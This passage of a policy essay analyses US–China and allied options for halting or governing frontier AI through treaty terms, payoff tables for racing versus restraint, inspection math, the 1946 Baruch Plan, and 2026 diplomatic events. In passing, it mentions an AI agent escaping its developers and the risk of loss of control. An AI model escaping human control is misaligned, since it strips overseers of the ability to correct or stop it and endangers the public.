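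The critics have a better argument about research. Safety researchers learn a lot by experimenting on capable models and using them as assistants, so a halt could slow the research that is supposed to make it safe to lift the halt. The draft partly allows for this. People could still study existing models, and the technical body could approve training runs above the cap for safety evaluations. Whether that is enough depends on how often the body approves such runs, and either superpower could veto an approval.

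How long a halt should last depends on how hard the safety problem is. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. The critics doubt that any agreement would hold that long, because leaders change, chips get cheaper and countries might suddenly pull out. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A government facing that choice would probably want to know which safety problems remained unsolved, so the treaty should require the technical body to publish a list and update it every year.

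## Why states would join or refuse

These clauses matter only if the United States and China sign a treaty, and each has reasons to keep racing. A government's choice depends on what it expects to gain from racing or holding back, and on what it thinks its rival will do. Game theorists put these expectations into a table of payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, but they help identify which beliefs would have to change before a treaty was worth signing.

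### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Suppose the United States and another country can each either race to build AGI or hold back. If both hold back, AI still brings benefits, but more slowly and safely, and each country gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 5 points but loses 1.5 to haste and expense, so it can expect 1 point (0.5 × 5 − 1.5).

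| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to race to build advanced AI. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (5 points instead of 3) or races too (1 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises alone do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

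*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-round game of this kind, in which the two countries get the most economic growth by cooperating. The stable outcome is even worse than in the previous game, because each country sabotages the other.

The first table leaves out the danger of AI itself. Suppose a race by one or both countries has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves each country with −10 points. A country that races alone then gets an average of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and the other payoffs that involve a race fall in the same way.

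| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

This is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. If China holds back, the United States now does best by holding back too (3 instead of 2). If China races, the United States should still race (−1.2 instead of −2). Both outcomes are stable, and expectations decide between them. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States should do the same when

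3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 2*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 44%

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 13%. Nobody can measure that chance, so two governments could agree about everything else and still disagree about a treaty. A government could even fear catastrophe enough to stop alone, though no leading AI power behaves as if it does. If a second racer raised the risk from 20% to 30%, for example, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, with a payoff of −2 instead of −2.3 if the rival raced.

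### What inspectors change

Inspections can turn the first game into the second even if nobody fears a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to catch up. If they detect it, the two countries race on equal terms and get 1 point each. A country that cheats therefore gets an average of 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, points. When *d* is above 50%, that is less than the 3 points it would get if both countries complied.

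Better inspections also protect the honest country, which gets 1 point instead of 0 when inspectors catch the cheat in time. It therefore needs less confidence in its rival before it holds back. The confidence it needs is (1 − *d*) ÷ (3*d* − 1).

| Chance of catching a cheat | What a cheat can expect | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 3 | 100% |
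| 60% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 6% |

If signing is the better choice whenever the chance of a rival cheating is below 80%, a government could think its rival would probably cheat and still do better by signing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. A pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

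Inspectors have to be quick as well as thorough. If a state that cheated kept enough of a lead after its discovery to expect 3 points, it would lose nothing by cheating, even if inspectors caught it every time. A fast intelligence explosion would make such a lead much more likely.

### What a lead changes

In the model so far, the two countries have been equally likely to win. If one is ahead, its expected payoff when both race is 5*w* − 1.5, where *w* is its chance of winning.

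| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff if both race | Follower's payoff if both race | Leader's gain from an equal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3 | −1 | 0 |

A commentary from LawAI also argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. But the follower gains most from an equal treaty when it is far behind, and it may not get one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal.

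The leader and the follower could agree on terms between equality and permanent second place for the follower. Mutual restraint is worth 6 points in total and a race is worth 2, so a leader with a 90% chance of winning could take 4 points and leave the follower 2, and both would be better off than if they raced. *IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a similar trade, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that promised not to seek nuclear weapons. For AI, the leader would share some technology and the follower would accept some restraint.

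Fear of catastrophe gives a leader a reason to join too. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a leader with a 90% chance of winning can expect 0.4 points from a race, compared with 3 from an equal treaty. A leader might also restrain itself for fear of attack. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who felt threatened by American AI might take extreme preventive action, and that the United States could lower this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. A leader could do this without giving up its lead, but rivals would have to trust a promise that it could break after winning. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants both sides to show restraint, offer assurances and become more resilient.

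### Whether restraint is rational for both

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, claim that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The payoffs partly support this, since both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race unless one has an overwhelming lead and little fear of catastrophe. But each government can decide only whether to restrain itself, and in a prisoner's dilemma, choosing restraint is a mistake.

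The claim therefore holds only if there is a serious chance of catastrophe or inspectors catch most cheating in time. Martin and Kelly rightly add verification in their second article. As of December 2026, though, inspectors could count chips and find large sites much better than they could check what the chips were being used for. The chance of detection might well be above 50% for an enormous training run but below that for a small one or for secret research.

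Restraint is easier to justify for China than for the United States. In October 2025, China had about a fifth as many H100-equivalents as the United States, so it is more likely to lose a race. China's main worry should be that the United States would keep its chips while in a treaty and then suddenly withdraw, so it would be sensible for China to demand limits on chips as well as on training. The case for American restraint depends much more on how dangerous Washington thinks AI is.

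The tables also treat each country as one player. A president near the end of a term may get credit for this year's growth and no blame for a later disaster, and companies lobby for their own plans. A leader can lose an election for choosing restraint even when restraint is rational for the country.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US might regulate domestically first and coordinate internationally later, partly because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. This would reduce the disadvantage of regulating first but not remove it, since China also trains its own models.

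### Offers and threats to Washington

A joint project of allies needs the United States even more than a treaty does, because most of the chips and leading companies are there. Under Forethought's plan, other countries would share the cost, which would save the United States about $422 billion on a $1 trillion project. Forethought also suggests that foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the project would not leave the United States wholly dominant, and that the best American researchers might prefer an international project to a national one and accept stricter security.

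The allies could also guarantee the project priority access to advanced chips, or perhaps promise to sell the best chips to nobody else. They could help persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and require the suppliers to improve their cybersecurity. The last benefit MacAskill lists is that foreign partners would add checks on power inside the project. That is a good reason for Americans to want foreign partners, but a president who wanted fewer checks would see it as a drawback.

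He also lists threats, and most have an obvious weakness.

| Threat | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or supply China instead | The machines contain American parts, and the allies rely on American protection |
| Forbid citizens to work on American AI projects | Many already live in the United States and could stay there |
| Close markets to American AI | Local firms would lose the best models |
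| Build a rival project, cut corners on safety or sell the model weights to China | It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and endanger the allies too |
| Buy up chips and use them only in a joint project | Washington can block the sales |
| Cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war | Allies are very unlikely to do this, and rivals would risk nuclear war |

The first threat is the most serious because American companies cannot quickly replace Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories. But each side could seriously harm the other, and the allies would have to stay united while the United States made offers to each of them separately.

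MacAskill accepts that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they may not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions. This argument holds only if allies ask for mild terms. If they wanted reliable kill switches or a real veto, they would need more credible threats.

MacAskill argues that if American leaders think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost matters most to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will spend almost any amount to be first, but other governments will also do more extreme things to avoid being left out. He thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that a project is more likely if they hold the second. In either case, the other founding countries have a simpler reason to join, since the alternative may be an AGI they have no control over.

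An American leader could still refuse because he expected to win, doubted the danger or thought China would cheat. Ratification is another obstacle, since a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and 34 senators can block it. The president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon them just as easily. A Chinese leader might worry that inspections would expose how far behind China was or give the American military a list of targets.

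### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States once offered to give up a decisive technology, and the offer failed. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, published a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to write. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee did not trust inspections alone, because a country could quickly switch a legal plant to making bombs. It wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that seizing those on its territory would give a state no large advantage and would alert the others.

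President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added the conditions that states that broke the rules would face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

Baruch spoke to the UN's new atomic commission on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, which was to first ban the bomb and destroy every existing one within three months. His proposal kept the veto. On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The American approach went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

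One explanation for the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan blames Baruch's demand for punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union was regularly outvoted at the UN, and the veto was its main protection. Acheson thought the talk of punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly lose Soviet acceptance.

Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused the proposal however it was worded. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, his spies had supplied much of the American design, and the work continued throughout the talks. Accepting would also have opened a closed country to foreign inspectors and mine owners.

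A third explanation is that the United States did not want an agreement enough to make real concessions. Under Baruch's plan, it would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union revealed its mines and stopped its research. It tested a bomb in the Pacific on 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the American monopoly might last twenty years, and a country that expects to lead for that long has little reason to share.

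These explanations are compatible, and Stalin's is probably the most important. But his programme only shows what he wanted under the terms he was offered, and nobody can know what he would have done with better ones. The order of the steps would have been a problem for any Soviet leader, because the side that gives up its option first ends up worst off if the other side stops halfway.

The AI proposals differ in how much say they give China. MacAskill would invite China to join after the Americans and their allies had written the rules, and China would have no veto, which repeats the terms Gromyko rejected. The MIRI draft has the United States and China stop together and gives them equal votes. China is much closer to the American frontier in AI than the Soviet Union was to a bomb in 1946, so given the payoffs above, a truce should appeal more to Washington now than it did then.

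### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the main diplomatic events of the autumn limited how capable an AI system anyone could build.

| Date | Event | Participants | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for control of frontier AI | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing specific |
| 23 September | Security Council briefing | Council members, a scientist and three company heads | Nothing |
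| 25–26 September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | One more meeting, and setting up the channel |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Six states, ten companies, four other groups | A shared framework for testing models, and publishing some results |
| 19 November | Shenzhen talks | United States and China | Nothing published |

Finland and Norway led the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which would not oblige them to create one. The institution could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain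 levels of ability.

The Finnish list has 22 names, but some reports counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Of the eight allies in MacAskill's founding group, only Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany signed.

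President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it, but that the Justice Department would watch it closely. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called that morning for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Macron wanted every region to be able to audit the models it used and to have its own computing power and models. A policy that helps more countries build frontier models also increases the number of countries a future treaty would have to restrain.

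France called the Security Council meeting on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

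Amodei's first suggestion is the easiest to adopt because few governments would gain by breaking it. For the same reason, it would do little about the race. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed widely about the race. The French foreign minister wanted AI to advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

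The countries that signed the Finnish call have little power to change this alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa, who said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wants every country to use what it does control. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he calls for licensing AI developers and barring companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets. A large enough group of countries could do this without American consent, though their citizens would lose access to the products until the companies complied.

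### Washington and Beijing

Three days after rejecting international control, Trump's government announced an agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the channel. It was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump therefore seems to object more to global institutions than to agreements in general, which favours plans that begin with two countries.

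The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty that banned superintelligence and allowed other AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups it created. The channel could prevent a crisis in which one government mistakes an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a hotline carries only what governments choose to say, so it does little to help detect treaty violations.

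The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails. It also reports that Trump did not define the superintelligence they had discussed. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions, nobody explained what the guardrails were.

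Meanwhile, American chip policy was moving towards competition. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Lawder and Chiacu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was many years behind in chips and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government could tighten such controls to get a rival to negotiate, as Salib proposes, but Bessent's explanation suggests that the aim was the lead itself. A larger lead makes a treaty less attractive to the country that has it. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

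### The Paris declaration

The Paris declaration of 9 November is more specific than the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

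The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and create a public collection of testing methods. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with evaluation by independent third parties.

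That last promise requires no more than national standards do, so a company in a country without any could keep it by doing nothing new. The declaration has no compute cap or penalties. Because companies signed it alongside governments, it is almost certainly a political promise rather than a treaty. Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it.

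It may still be useful. Two governments cannot agree to stop at a dangerous level of ability until they measure that ability in the same way, and common tests are a step towards that. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are on the list, it would also cover some of the most advanced models if the companies keep their word.

### How long treaties take

Intelsat's permanent terms took effect four years after talks on them began. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 13 times in four years. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and counts a length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time.

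| Agreement | Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | Moscow talks to entry into force, July–October 1963 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Intelsat's interim terms | American law to agreement, 1962–1964 | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Intelsat's permanent terms | Start of talks to entry into force, 1969–1973 | 48 | 13.3 | 10,000 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signature to entry into force, 1993–1997 | 51 | 14.2 | 18,000 times |

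The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Ten thousand times that is more than a century of full-time work. The trend could slow, and the measure means little for tasks of that length, so this is not a forecast. But even if each doubling took twice as long, AI could complete tasks a hundred times longer by the time the members had finished. A limit negotiators chose at the start would be badly out of date.

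The test ban was quick because only three powers negotiated it and each could verify the others' compliance largely with its own instruments. It also followed five years of failed talks, and the negotiators left out underground tests, which they could not agree on. A treaty between the United States and China on the largest training runs might be similarly quick. A treaty that banned research and opened laboratories to inspectors would probably take as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

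Governments can save time by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which the Vienna Convention allows, and by settling its wording before there is political demand for it. One reason MacAskill gives for working out the details of an international project now is that some event could suddenly change political opinion, and leaders might then want to move quickly.
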